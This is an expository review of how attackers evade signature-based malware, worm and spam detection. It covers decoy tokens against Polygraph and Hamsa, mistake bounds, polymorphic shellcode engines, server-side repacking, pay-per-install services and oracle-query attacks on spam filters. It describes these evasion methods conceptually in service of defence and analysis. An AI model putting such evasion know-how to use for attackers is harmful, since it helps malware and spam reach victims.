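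In one version, each copy of the worm includes each decoy with a high probability. Suppose there are 400 decoys and each appears in 99.5% of copies. After 100 samples, about 242 decoys will have appeared in every one, so a conjunction signature requires all 242. About 30% of new copies contain all of them, and the signature misses the other 70%. Hamsa stops adding tokens once its signature is specific enough, and it missed 5% in the same conditions.

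In the other version, every copy starts with all the decoys. Once a signature is in use, the worm leaves out one decoy and the signature stops matching. The learner receives a new copy, removes the missing decoy from the signature and publishes an update. The worm then leaves out another. With 400 decoys, the attacker can do this 400 times. He has to notice when each new signature takes effect, which is a simple case of learning about a filter by testing it.

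Newsome and colleagues simulated a worm attacking a million vulnerable machines while the learner watched 1,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses. They assumed each new signature reached everyone instantly. Between samples, the worm infected about one in a thousand of the remaining vulnerable machines. Without decoys, the learner needed five samples, and the worm infected 4,990 machines, or about 0.5%. When the worm used 400 decoys and dropped them one by one, it infected 330,000, or 33%.

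In the cost model, decoys reduce coverage because a signature that should have matched every copy matches only those made before the next change. To produce the new variant, the attacker only has to omit two bytes. Even instant, free updates would not have saved the 330,000 machines, because the learner still had to wait for a sample after each change.

Polygraph's Bayes signatures resisted these attacks, because their threshold depended on how often normal traffic matched and extra decoys only raised a worm's score. But they were vulnerable to decoys copied from a minority of legitimate traffic. Legitimate requests that contained all the decoys could score higher than the worm, which contained only some of them, and the defender then had to block those requests or let every worm through.

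Hamsa's guarantee did not rule out such problems, because it covers only worms already in the collection. Newsome and colleagues suggested finding learners with a proven limit on their mistakes, or analysing how an exploit affects the program it attacks.

### How many mistakes an attacker can force

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, worked out how well any learner that generates signatures could do. In their model, an item is malicious exactly when it contains all n necessary tokens. For each necessary token, the attacker creates a set of r tokens, including the real one, that look equally likely to the learner, which gives r^n possible signatures.

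Items arrive one at a time. The learner labels each one malicious or harmless, finds out the correct label and may then change its signature. Each wrong label counts as a mistake. The model makes the learner's task easier by assuming that the answers it receives are always correct and by allowing any kind of rule, not only a conjunction. The attacker knows how the learner works but not necessarily how its operator has tuned it.

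The table gives the minimum number of mistakes an attacker can force, with a worked example for n = 10 and r = 1,000. Logarithms are base 2. In the last two rows, t = 0, which means the learner may not make that kind of error.

| Learner | Mistakes an attacker can force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic learner | n log r | about 100 |
| Any randomised learner | ½ n log r on average | about 50 |
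| Fewer than t false positives allowed | (n − t)(r − 1) missed attacks | 9,990 |
| Fewer than t missed attacks allowed | r^(n/(t+1)) − 1 false positives | 10^30 − 1 |

An attacker can work out a deterministic learner's answers in advance and arrange for them to be wrong. He sends an item that contains half of the 1,000 candidates for one token and all the candidates for the other nine. If the learner will label the item malicious, he chooses the real token from the missing half, which makes the item harmless. If the learner will label it harmless, he chooses the real token from the half he sent, which makes it malicious. Each mistake eliminates only half of the remaining candidates for that token. Reducing 1,000 candidates to one takes about ten halvings, so the learner makes about 100 mistakes across the ten tokens.

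Venkataraman and colleagues also note that the existing algorithm Winnow makes at most about n(log r + log n) mistakes, or roughly 130 here. A learner allowed both kinds of error can therefore come close to the minimum.

A learner that must never raise a false alarm does much worse. It can label an item malicious only if the item contains every token that might still be necessary, because an item that lacks one of them might be harmless. If the attacker sends a real attack with one decoy missing, the learner has to let it through and learns only that this decoy was unnecessary. There are 999 decoys for each of the ten tokens, so the attacker can do this 9,990 times. The worm that dropped its 400 decoys one at a time used the same method.

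The opposite rule, never miss an attack, produces a huge number of mistakes because the learner must flag any item that matches even one possible signature. The attacker sends harmless items that each contain one candidate for each of the ten tokens, and each false positive eliminates only one of the 10^30 possible signatures.

The two numbers differ so much because a malicious example is far more informative than a harmless one. A malicious example contains every necessary token, so the learner can eliminate every candidate absent from it. A harmless example shows only that at least one necessary token is missing. Allowing a few errors helps a lot. With at most eight errors of the restricted kind (t = 9), both formulas give 999.

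Security companies are much closer to the no-false-positives case than to the other, as Symantec's ceiling of 0.1% suggests. In the worm simulation, 9,990 missed samples would be enough for the worm to infect practically every vulnerable machine. But 9,990 two-byte decoys take up about 20 kilobytes in the first copy, and some exploits don't have that much space.

### Why the learner eventually succeeds, and when it does so sooner

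All these numbers are finite because the true signature stays the same. Each mistake rules out some candidate signatures, and the attacker cannot bring them back while the exploit needs the same tokens. If he moves to a different flaw, the necessary tokens change and the count of mistakes starts again. Newsome and colleagues had also assumed that each update used every sample so far, because a system trained only on its latest ten samples could be fooled by the same decoys indefinitely.

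Venkataraman and colleagues also considered an easier task, in which the learner must correctly label attacks and the harmless traffic that regularly occurs, but may mislabel harmless items that nobody sends in practice. How much this helps depends on the overlap ratio d, the largest share of the true signature's tokens that appear together in normal traffic. If the signature has ten tokens and normal items contain at most five of them, d is 0.5.

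For learners that add up token scores and compare the total with a threshold, the minimum number of forced mistakes falls to log r in base 1/d. With r = 1,000, that is three mistakes at d = 0.1, about ten at d = 0.5, and about 66 at d = 0.9, which is close to the general bound. When there is little overlap, even an imprecise signature can separate attacks from ordinary traffic, so the learner does not need to identify every token. These figures are minimums, so a low d makes success possible but does not guarantee it.

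Polygraph's tests included both kinds of exploit. The BIND exploit had two necessary tokens, and none of a million ordinary requests contained both, so d is 0.5. Most of the Apache exploit's tokens were standard parts of a web request, and about three ordinary requests contained all of them. Li and colleagues argued that the BIND pattern should be common, because most flaws are found in rarely used code and requests that reach that code are unusual.

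### Six engines and the case for modelling normal traffic

Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007), in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, asked how varied malicious code can become. Shellcode is the code an exploit delivers to its victim. Attackers usually encrypt it, as they do a virus body, and put a decryption routine of 30 to 50 bytes in front. The researchers treated that routine as the hardest part to disguise.

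They ran the same shellcode 10,000 times through each of six mutation engines: ADMmutate, CLET and four from the Metasploit toolkit. They then treated each decryption routine of n bytes as a point in n-dimensional space and defined two measures:

- Variation strength is the average spread of an engine's points along the main axes of the cloud they form. An engine whose routines fill more of the space needs more signatures to cover them.
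- Propagation strength is the average distance between two routines from the same engine, after rotating one of them to give the closest match. The researchers reduce it in proportion to the number of byte positions that never change.

They multiplied the two and divided the product by the product for random bytes, so an engine with purely random output would score 1. ADMmutate scored 0.91, CLET 0.63 and Shikata Ga Nai, the best of the Metasploit engines, 0.62. The other three scored 0.42, 0.09 and 0.07.

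The CLET engine had a high score of 0.63, but every routine it produced contained the same nine bytes, so one string matched all of them. The researchers thought this would be easy to fix and built a combined engine that hid CLET's routine behind ADMmutate's.

Song and colleagues also searched for short pieces of code that modify memory close to themselves, as a decryption routine must. Starting from known examples, their program altered and recombined ten-byte strings and kept those that behaved this way. After several weeks it had found about two million, with no sign of running out, and their bytes were spread almost evenly over the possible values. They concluded that signatures for 30-byte routines might have to cover a space of about 2^240 possibilities.

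The search is good evidence that such code is plentiful and has no typical appearance. It is weaker evidence about the number of signatures needed. Two million strings are a tiny fraction of the 2^80 possible ones, and a string that modifies nearby memory need not be a complete decryption routine. More importantly, the figure of 2^240 depends on each signature matching only one routine. Polygraph's signatures did not use the decryption routine at all, and its tests had already replaced the routine with random bytes.

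Song and colleagues concluded that modelling normal content was more promising than modelling malicious content. Legitimate traffic at a single site is fairly regular, so a system could learn what it looks like and treat everything else as suspicious. They proposed sending unusual requests to a closely monitored copy of the server, so that a false positive would only delay a harmless request slightly.

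The researchers used their own engine to show a weakness in this approach. In a simulation, about 200 bytes of padding made an attack's mix of bytes resemble that of normal traffic. The simulated attacker already knew the target mix, but a real attacker would have to estimate it, so the researchers advised defenders to keep their profiles secret. The longer version, *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode* (Song, Locasto and colleagues, 2009), also expressed doubt that certain statistical models would remain practical in the long term.

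### Signatures that describe the flaw

A signature can also be based on the flaw itself, rather than on a comparison of normal and malicious content. *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (Brumley, Newsome and colleagues, 2006) defines such a signature by what an input does to the program. The inputs to catch are all those that make the program meet a condition for unsafe behaviour, such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data. The signature has to recognise these inputs without running the program.

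The example is a small program that reserves four bytes for a web address and copies in whatever the user sends. The signature matches a request that begins with "g" or "G", followed by up to four spaces and then at least five other characters. An attacker can change all five characters and the signature will still match, because any five overflow the four reserved bytes.

The method needs only one sample of an attack. It records the instructions the program ran on that sample, identifies where the unsafe behaviour happened and works out which other inputs would lead there. Brumley and colleagues' prototype did this for several real flaws using only the compiled program. According to eWeek's *Academics Create Automatic Signature Generation Prototype*, Brumley acknowledged that the prototype had succeeded only in research settings.

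Decoys do not affect this analysis because they play no part in triggering the flaw. In the 2008 theorem's terms, each necessary feature has no lookalikes, so r = 1. All the forced-mistake formulas then give zero, because log 1 is 0, r − 1 is 0, and 1 raised to any power, minus 1, is 0.

The method also has drawbacks, which depend on the form of the signature. A signature can be a simplified copy of the program, which can be exact but may run forever on some inputs. It can also be a set of logical conditions without loops, which always finishes but has to approximate some of the program's behaviour. The fastest form is a regular expression, a text pattern that intrusion detection systems already used, but it cannot count and so handles many conditions badly. Brumley and colleagues showed that only the first form can avoid both false positives and misses. For the other two, they chose to accept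 misses rather than false positives.

Some of those misses occur because a program with loops can have infinitely many paths to the same unsafe instruction, and the analysis has to work through them in stages. An attacker who uses a path the analysis has not yet reached gets through, but finding such a path is harder than changing padding.

Song and colleagues objected that an exploit of a flaw may contain very little that is distinctive. The Slammer worm's exploit contained essentially one telltale byte, with the value 4, which is common in ordinary traffic. This is a serious problem for a signature made of strings. A signature that describes the flaw can also specify how long a field must be before it overflows, so it does not depend on rare bytes.

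Their conclusion therefore holds for decryption routines and for flaws that nobody has seen exploited. No one can write a signature for an unknown flaw, but a model of normal traffic might detect the first attack. Once a defender has a sample, a description of the flaw works better, because padding that makes an attack look normal does not help it evade a rule based on how the program handles the input.

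Polygraph and vulnerability signatures can do little against a malicious program that a user installs willingly. Such a program does not have to exploit a flaw, so its author may not have to keep any particular request format, return address or overflow from one variant to the next.

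## Mass-produced malware and the move beyond signatures, 2006 to 2020

By the late 2000s, criminals wrote malware mainly to make money. Symantec (2009) reported that 90% of the threats it detected in 2008 tried to steal confidential information. Unlike the viruses of the 1990s, a program that steals passwords does not have to infect other files. The attacker can keep it on a server for victims' computers to download, and the server can give each victim a different file.

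### An engine that defenders never see

In what antivirus researchers call server-side polymorphism, the mutation engine sits on a remote server instead of inside the virus, as SC Magazine's *The emergence of crimeware as a service* explains. *Detecting Polymorphic Malware*, a paper from the antivirus company Lavasoft, describes the steps. An infected computer reports to the attacker's server and asks for instructions. The server repacks or re-encrypts the malicious program with a random key, which produces a file that no analyst has seen before. The attacker can scan the new file with popular antivirus products before sending it, to make sure none of them detects it.

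In *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues requested the same program 27 times in a row from the server of Zlob, a criminal service that distributes malware. They received 27 working files, all the same size but each with a different hash.

Analysts in the 1990s could take an engine apart because every infected file contained it. When the engine stays on a server, analysts have only the files it has produced so far and must infer from them what later files will have in common, as Polygraph did with worms. The attacker can also replace the engine overnight without touching computers that are already infected.

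Generic decryption still helped, because a packed program has to unpack itself before it can run. But packers, the programs that do the repacking, also improved. Caballero and colleagues report that the more sophisticated ones added checks for debuggers and virtual machines, which analysts use to run suspicious software safely. A program that detects one of these tools can stay packed.

Antivirus companies also had to send out an update for each new version. SC Magazine's *Threat of the month* describes attackers emailing so many slightly different versions each hour that they overwhelmed products that needed a separate fix for each one.

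### What the counts count

Symantec wrote more than 1.6 million signatures in 2008, about 4,400 a day and over 60% of all those it had ever made. Griffin and colleagues, who worked there, explain that most signatures in use were hashes.

*Symantec logs 100 per cent rise in new malware* (Muncaster, 2010) reports that Symantec found 240 million new malicious programs in 2009, twice as many as in 2008. Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report* (2016) gives 317 million for 2014 and 431 million, or nearly 1.2 million a day, for 2015. Kaspersky's *The number of the year* (2025) gives an average of 500,000 malicious files a day for 2025, 7% more than in 2024.

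Each company counts what its own products and sources find, so Kaspersky's figure does not mean that malware has halved since 2015. Hines (2009), in *Attack Variants Living Shorter Shelf-Lives*, reported that the Spanish company Panda recorded 12 million new samples in the first seven months of 2009, about a twelfth of Symantec's rate for that year.

Even Symantec's figures for 2008 are hard to reconcile. If the 240 million new programs it found in 2009 were double the previous year's total, it found about 120 million in 2008. Griffin and colleagues put the number of distinct samples it observed that year at just over one million. Presumably one figure counts files that Symantec's products found on customers' computers and the other counts files that reached its laboratories. The apparent coverage of its signatures depends on which count is used. Symantec wrote 1.6 million signatures in 2008,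 which works out to about 75 files per signature on the larger count and less than one on the smaller.

Changes within one company's series are more informative. Symantec's annual total grew rapidly, but not at a steady exponential rate. It doubled in 2009, rose by about a third in total over the next five years, and then rose 36% in 2015.

All of these totals count files as different if their hashes differ. In *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, a study of data from Symantec's customers, Li, Roundy and colleagues point out that two files that differ by a single bit are distinct, even if they do exactly the same thing. So a total of 431 million new files is a poor measure of how many new programs people wrote. In Symantec's figures for Android phones, for example, the number of new malware families (groups of related programs) fell from 46 in 2014 to 18 in 2015, while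 the number of new variants rose from 2,227 to 3,944.

Users did not necessarily face more attacks as the number of variants grew. Symantec found malware in one email out of 196 in 2013, one in 244 in 2014 and one in 220 in 2015. The share of email that was malicious stayed roughly constant, while attackers varied the contents of those emails more.

A new file may also match an old signature. OPSWAT, a security vendor, cites a report from its competitor Webroot that 94% of new malware was polymorphic, with virtually every sample appearing only once. OPSWAT points out that antivirus products would still detect many of those samples the first time they appeared.

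Li, Roundy and colleagues examined 800 malware families and found that 31% appeared only as singletons, files present on exactly one computer. Those families produced over 80% of all malicious singletons. Another 60% of families never used singletons, and they accounted for many detections because their files turned up on many computers. A relatively small group of attackers therefore produced most of the distinct files, while a signature for a single file from the other attackers could still protect many people.

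### Repacking for a paying market

Caballero and colleagues measured how often attackers changed their files by studying pay-per-install services, which install a client's malware on victims' computers and charge for each installation. The services often subcontract to affiliates, who find the victims. In 2010 and 2011, a thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the United States or Britain and $7 to $8 in the cheapest regions, mostly in Asia.

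The researchers wrote programs that imitated the services' download software and repeatedly requested malware from four services, using addresses in up to 15 countries. Between August 2010 and February 2011 they downloaded more than a million files, of which 9,153 were distinct. At least 12 of the 20 most common malware families on a security company's list used such services.

In August 2010, the average malware family changed its file every 11 days. The table applies the exposure formula L/T to this and other rates from that month, assuming that a signature arrives one day after each new file and catches only that file.

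| Malware | Average time between new files | Share of time without a signature |
|---|---|---|
| All families | 11 days | 9% |
| Ten most downloaded families | 6.5 days | 15% |
| Rustock, which sent spam | 2.1 days | 47% |
| Hiloti, which installed other malware | 0.8 days | 100% |
| Securitysuite, a fake antivirus product | 0.4 days | 100% |

The ten most downloaded families changed their files every 6.5 days on average, but most changed faster than that, because two that hardly changed raised the average. Five changed their files every 2.2 days or faster, so a one-day delay would have left their victims exposed at least 45% of the time. Reducing exposure to 9% for Securitysuite would have required either a delay of under 50 minutes or signatures that each caught about 30 successive files.

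About 52% of the threats Panda tracked in 2009 circulated for less than 24 hours before other variants replaced them. A hash signature that takes a day to reach users arrives too late to catch any of those files.

Clients of the pay-per-install services bought packers from third parties, and reliable prices for packers are harder to find than prices for installations. Li, Roundy and colleagues describe packers as inexpensive or free. Zlob's server repacked its program on every request, so each repacking can't have taken much computing. Toolkits that produced the malware itself cost more. According to Muncaster, the Zeus toolkit, which automated the creation of data-stealing programs, sold for as little as $700. At that price, a buyer who made a thousand variants would pay 70 cents for each, and one who made ten would pay $70 for each.

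### How many files one string can catch

Griffin and colleagues built Hancock, the system that chose 48-byte strings automatically, because one hash per file was no longer manageable. Their largest test began with 112,156 malicious files from 2007 and 2008. They set aside 59% of these because the files were packed in ways that Symantec's tools could not undo. At its loosest settings, Hancock caught 14.1% of the remaining 46,288 files, which is less than 6% of the original set.

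The strictest settings caught 4.4% without a false positive, but another run covered 11.3% with 715 signatures and also had no false positives. That run rejected any string whose position varied too much from file to file, because such variation suggests that the files contain the string for unrelated reasons. Customers had many programs that were not in the test collection, so Symantec's analysts also inspected the signatures by eye and preferred those that seemed specific to malicious code.

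The main obstacle was coverage rather than computing time. The 7,305 candidate strings that matched nothing in the harmless collection would together have covered only 31.7% of the unpacked files. Apart from a week spent once on modelling legitimate software, a run took about 80 hours on one large machine, or roughly three minutes for each of the 1,650 signatures.

The low coverage surprised Griffin and colleagues more than anything else in the project. They suspected that malware authors had moved from a few families with many variants each to many families with few variants each. A string that recurs in a large family is easy to recognise as characteristic of it, but a string shared by only three or four files could easily be library code.

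Signatures made of several shorter strings did better, as they had against worms. With four 16-byte parts, 54 signatures covered 26.2% with no false positives, about double the coverage of single strings. The researchers tested them on a smaller collection of harmless software, 35 gigabytes instead of 213, so the result is less certain. They also expected scans with these signatures to take longer.

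### Reputation, and files that only one computer has

Distributing so many signatures was also becoming a problem. With a cloud lookup, the scanner sends a file's hash to the company's servers and gets a verdict back, so a signature added once takes effect for every connected user. This removes distribution time from the update delay, but someone still has to find and analyse the file first, and the lookup finds nothing if the next victim receives a different file.

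File reputation systems judge a file by where it appears. Li, Roundy and colleagues describe Polonium, which considers how well maintained the computers that have the file are. *Guilt by Association* presents Aesop, a Symantec system that looks at which other files usually accompany it, using records of 10.1 billion files on 119 million computers. A file that nearly always appears with known malware is probably malicious too. An attacker can't change where the file appears by altering its bytes.

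Both systems can classify a file only after it has appeared on several computers. In 2012, 75% of known malicious files were singletons, meaning they appeared on only one computer, and by 2015 the share was 86%.

It might seem simple to distrust any file that nobody else has, which would turn cheap variation against the attacker. But most files that only one computer has are harmless. Jonas, Herley and colleagues (2011) collected file records from 20.7 million Windows computers over 13 months, and more than half of all the files appeared on a single computer and never again. Li, Roundy and colleagues found 80 harmless singletons for every malicious one. They trace many to ordinary software practices:

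- Microsoft's .NET system compiles programs on the user's own computer, and the result is usually unique to that computer.
- Some software companies write a serial number or licence key into the program file.
- Tools that protect programs against copying or tampering rewrite them, much as a malware packer does.
- An interrupted download leaves part of a file, which has its own hash.

A product that blocked every singleton would therefore block 80 harmless files for each malicious one. Li, Roundy and colleagues instead trained a classifier, a model that learns from examples which files to allow and which to block. They first filtered out files that closely resembled common harmless singletons. The classifier then used about 1,300 features of the remaining files, such as words in the file name, the file's layout and the Windows functions it calls. It caught 92% of malicious singletons with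 a false positive rate of 1.4%.

The Windows functions that malware needs stay nearly the same across variants. An attacker can easily add calls that the program doesn't need, but can't remove the ones it uses to take over a computer. Packing the file hides those calls but leaves recognisable traces, which the classifier also learned. The researchers did not try to unpack any files.

The drawback is a false positive rate of 1.4%, which is 14 times the ceiling that Symantec set for its signatures. If that rate applied to all harmless singletons, the classifier would flag about 11 harmless files for every 9 malicious ones it caught, and the filter was meant to improve on that ratio. Reputation also requires customers to report which files they have, and Li, Roundy and colleagues note that privacy and bandwidth limited how much information the company could collect.

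### Watching what a program does

Behavioural detection looks at what a program does when it runs, such as which servers it contacts or which files it changes. Repacking does not change this behaviour. Caballero and colleagues ran every file from the pay-per-install services in an isolated laboratory and sorted the files into families using signatures they wrote for the network traffic. Their signatures for August 2010 classified 92% of that month's downloads, 86% of September's and 77% of October's. The average family would have changed its file about eight times in those three months, so a hash from early August would have stopped matching new copies long before October.

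These figures count downloads. When the researchers counted each distinct file once, the August signatures classified only 36%. They doubted this figure meant much, because a single unclassified program that was repacked often could make up a large part of the rest. They were also separating one kind of malware from another, which is easier than separating malware from all the legitimate programs on a network. The signatures that relied on the addresses the malware contacted stopped working soonest.

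Running every suspicious file takes far more computing than scanning it. Griffin and colleagues ruled it out for Hancock because it would have taken too much computing at the rate malware arrived. Attackers can also make this method unreliable. Securitysuite's distributors used one version that detected virtual machines alongside another that did not. When a file stayed silent, Caballero and colleagues had to run it again on an ordinary computer.

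A product can instead watch programs on the customer's own machine, where hiding would serve no purpose for the malware. However, the malware may do some of its damage before the product recognises it, and many suspicious actions also have innocent explanations. SecurityWeek's *Getting a Handle on the Scale of Modern Malware* reports that 30% of one large set of malware samples sent custom or unidentifiable traffic to their controllers and that many used newly registered web addresses. It says that only some organisations could block on these signs alone, and that the others would have to combine them with further evidence.

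### Allowing only known programs

With allowlisting, the defender lists the programs that may run and blocks everything else, so a new variant is no more likely to get through than an old one. In the cost model, the attacker's cost of producing a variant no longer matters, and the defender's work depends on how often legitimate software changes.

The same data on singletons suggest that work would be manageable on some computers. Almost 40% of the computers that Li, Roundy and colleagues studied had few or no singleton files. A Citrix program for running virtual desktops appeared about 4,400 times as often on computers without harmless singletons as on computers with them, presumably because companies manage such machines tightly. The work would be harder on programmers' computers, where some development tools generate thousands of unique program files. A defender would have to approve each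 file or trust whatever the tool produces, and if the defender trusted the tool, an attacker could try to use it.

Apple's App Store is a widely used allowlist, since an iPhone ordinarily runs only apps that Apple has reviewed. Symantec credited this screening for the small number of malicious iPhone apps. The company had identified four families of iPhone malware before 2015, then found nine new ones that year.

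Two of the 2015 cases involved attackers who got malicious code onto the list instead of varying it. In the first, someone hid malicious code in unofficial copies of Xcode, Apple's software for writing apps, and distributed them. Developers who used these copies unknowingly built the code into their own apps, which Apple then approved. Symantec put the number of infected apps at up to 4,000. In the second, the malware YiSpecter carried the kind of certificate Apple issues to companies so they can give employees private apps without a review.

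Apple can revoke such a certificate, which disables every app signed with it, including all the variants an attacker has signed. To continue, the attacker must steal another certificate or get one by paying Apple's fee and passing its checks.

### What an attacker has to change

Signatures still had uses as these methods spread. SecurityWeek's article describes an analysis of more than 26,000 malware samples from company networks. Several antivirus products had failed to detect any of them when they first appeared. Over 40% of the samples were related, with shared features in the header or body that a network device could use to block them in real time. Hash matching would have treated these files, more than 10,000 in all, as separate threats.

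The finding has limits. The analyst identified the common features after collecting the files, but a signature helps only with files that arrive after it does. The article does not report how many signatures would be needed or how many harmless files they would have matched, and nearly 60% of the samples shared no such features. Still, it sensibly proposes using signatures to remove the mass-produced files so that people have time for attacks aimed specifically at their organisation. Sorting the files by machine is practical on a large scale. Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti write in *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* that a security company can collect more than a million unique files a day, of which only a tiny number ever interest a human expert.

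In *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), the security specialist David Bianco ranked the things a defender can detect by how hard they are for an attacker to change, with the easiest at the bottom. The table runs from the bottom up.

| What the defender detects | What the attacker must do to avoid it |
|---|---|
| File hash | Change one unused bit |
| Internet address of a server | Switch to another, perhaps automatically through a proxy |
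| Domain name | Register and host a new one, which can take a day or two to work everywhere |
| Traces in network traffic or on the computer | Work out what gave the tool away, then reconfigure or rebuild it |
| The tool itself | Find or write another tool and learn to use it |
| Tactics and techniques | Learn a different way of working, or give up |

Bianco puts hashes at the bottom level of his pyramid and antivirus signatures at the second-highest, if they still recognise a file after moderate changes. "Signature" therefore covers both one of the easiest things for an attacker to change and one of the hardest. The argument that easily produced variants have defeated signatures applies mainly to hashes.

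Bianco wrote the piece because he thought defenders were concentrating on the lower levels. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant had published a report on a group of hackers. The report listed many of their domain names and described more than 40 of their tools in detail. Bianco saw plenty of discussion of the domain names but very little of the tools.

The ranking covers only the attacker's costs and does not measure them. The levels that hurt an attacker most can also take the defender a lot of work. A hash almost never matches a harmless file, but a rule that detects a technique has to distinguish an attacker's use of it from the same actions by an administrator. Adams and colleagues, whose method builds on the pyramid, aim for rules that are both accurate and hard to evade.

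The cost of producing a new variant also depends on whether the attacker can find out in advance what the defender detects. The pay-per-install services tested each repacked file against antivirus products, but they told clients and affiliates not to use the free scanning websites. Those sites often pass files to antivirus companies, which can then write signatures for them. A product that reports unknown files to its maker creates the same risk. The attacker can test on a disconnected computer, but then he doesn't find out how the company's servers would have classified the file.

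## Spam filters, paraphrase and search by repeated testing, 2002 to 2025

Malware authors can change a program's bytes but not what the program has to do on a computer. Spammers have more freedom because they can change an email in any way that still conveys its meaning to the reader, and no byte pattern captures that meaning.

Early spam filters looked for fixed phrases. Users wrote rules by hand, such as one rejecting any message with "Free softwares!!" in its subject line, and needed another rule when the next message offered "Cheap softwares!!". Brian Hayes gives this example in *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (American Scientist, 2007), which also looks at how many ways a spammer could write a single filtered word.

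### One word, a million spellings

Hayes started from Rob Cockerham's count of the characters that could replace each letter of "Viagra": 3 for V, 12 for I, 17 for A, 2 for G and 3 for R. A occurs twice, so the word has 3 × 12 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 17 = 62,424 spellings. Cockerham then allowed any of 192 characters in each of the seven positions before, between and after the letters, which multiplies the total by 192^7 to about 6 × 10^20. Hayes thought most of these would be unreadable to people as well as to filters, and estimated that a million or more would be readable.

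A blocklist entry for one spelling of "Viagra" covers only that spelling. A short program could print all million spellings, but spammers used very few of them. Hayes read about 10,000 spam messages and found 113 spellings. In the 88,324 messages he had received over three years, "V1agra" appeared more than 400 times, and the ordinary spelling was the most common. As with the virus kits of 1992, variants were easy to produce long before many people used them.

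The filter on Hayes's computer sent nearly all of these messages to the junk folder, whatever the spelling. By then many filters learned from examples, an approach that the programmer Paul Graham popularised in 2002. Such a filter gives each word a score between 0 and 1, roughly the share of its appearances that occur in spam. Graham combined two scores a and b as

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)),

and the formula extends to any number of words. Legitimate mail almost never contains "V1agra", so once a user has marked a few such messages as spam, the misspelling itself becomes strong evidence. The update costs the user a few clicks.

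Adding innocent words works better for the spammer. If the only telling word in a message scores 0.99, the message is almost certainly spam, but adding three words that score 0.1 each lowers the combined score to about 0.12. Partly for this reason, spammers padded their messages with random words, news items and passages from Dickens. Some may also have hoped to raise the scores of ordinary words until filters began blocking legitimate mail. A review that Hayes cites concluded that this second trick would probably work only if the spammer could find out which messages got through.

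### What testing is worth to an attacker

Oracle access is the ability to submit items to a detector and see whether it flags them. A spammer can get it by opening an account with an email provider and sending himself test messages. An article on the news site 150sec describes another method, in which the spammer puts an invisible image in each message. When the recipient opens the message, their mail program fetches the image from the spammer's server. According to the article, spammers needed hundreds of added words without this signal and fewer than thirty with it.

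Suppose that a share q of rewritten messages gets past the filter, and that writing and testing one version costs c. If each attempt has the same independent chance of passing, the attacker needs 1/q attempts on average and pays c/q for a version that works. With q = 1% and c = $0.001, that is ten cents. He can then send a million copies of that version until the filter changes, whereas the filter would block 99% of untested messages. If the filter blocked 99.9% of rewritten messages, finding a version that works would cost a dollar on average.

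This arithmetic assumes that he guesses blindly. An attacker who learns from each answer can do better.

### The cheapest message that gets through

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, worked out how many tests such an attacker needs. He starts with one spam message that the filter blocks and one legitimate message that it passes. He can submit any other message but learns only whether the filter blocked it. Each change to his ideal sales pitch costs him sales, so he wants the unblocked message with the lowest total cost. He does not need to reconstruct the whole filter to find it.

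Their main results concern linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and block it if the total exceeds a threshold. If the features can take any numerical value, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. He changes the spam one feature at a time to match the legitimate message. At some point the verdict flips, which identifies a feature that matters.
2. He adjusts that feature until the message is only just acceptable.
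3. He changes each of the other features in turn until the verdict flips again. The size of the change shows how much weight the feature carries.

The best attack then changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. The attacker can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible cost, and the number of tests needed grows as a power of the number of features, not exponentially.

Words are harder because a message either contains a word or doesn't, so the attacker cannot adjust one gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that determining whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, but the attacker doesn't need that information. He starts with a message that passes the filter and lists the changes that separate it from his ideal spam. He then repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with a different one, whenever the resulting message still passes. When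 no such step is left, he has at most twice the minimum number of changes, provided every change counts equally.

Suppose a spam message scores 10 and the filter blocks anything above 4. The attacker can add any of five innocent words, which lower the score by 5, 3, 2, 2 and 1 respectively. His current version contains the words worth 3, 2 and 2, so it scores 3. Dropping any of them would get the message blocked, but he can replace the two words worth 2 with the one worth 5. The message then scores 2 with only two added words. A single word would not be enough, because even the one worth 5 would leave the score at 5.

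The guarantee follows from these swaps. If a version with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most effective change would do more than the two least effective changes in the current version combined, and the attacker would already have replaced those two with it.

Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, close to Graham's, and the other a maximum entropy filter, which sets its weights differently. They ran the search 1,000 times for each filter and each list of words the attacker might try.

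| Attacker's word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 |

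More than half of the results were within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. The short lists cut the number of tests by about 90% and required only a few more word changes. The table leaves out the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum entropy runs that failed at the first step because no swap of words in the body changed the filter's verdict. Lowd and Meek expected that a different pair of starting emails would usually solve this.

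*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the result from linear filters to any filter whose blocked items or allowed items form a region without dents or holes. Its method does not reconstruct the boundary between the two. The number of tests is still polynomial, according to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017).

### Limits on testing

The theorems do not account for the time and money that tests take. At one test message a second, 261,000 tests take three days. If the provider allows 100 a day per account, they take more than seven years, and even 9,000 tests take three months. But an attacker with 1,000 accounts can finish all 261,000 in under three days, so the limit protects the filter only to the extent that accounts are expensive or hard to get.

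Delay also matters because filters change. Lowd and Meek left open whether what an attacker learns about today's filter helps against tomorrow's retrained one, and whether their method works against a filter that sometimes answers at random. The mistake bounds for learned signatures cover the opposite case, where the attack's necessary features stay fixed and the defender learns. A filter trained on one person's mail is another obstacle, because the spammer has no test account for it and would have to repeat the search for every recipient.

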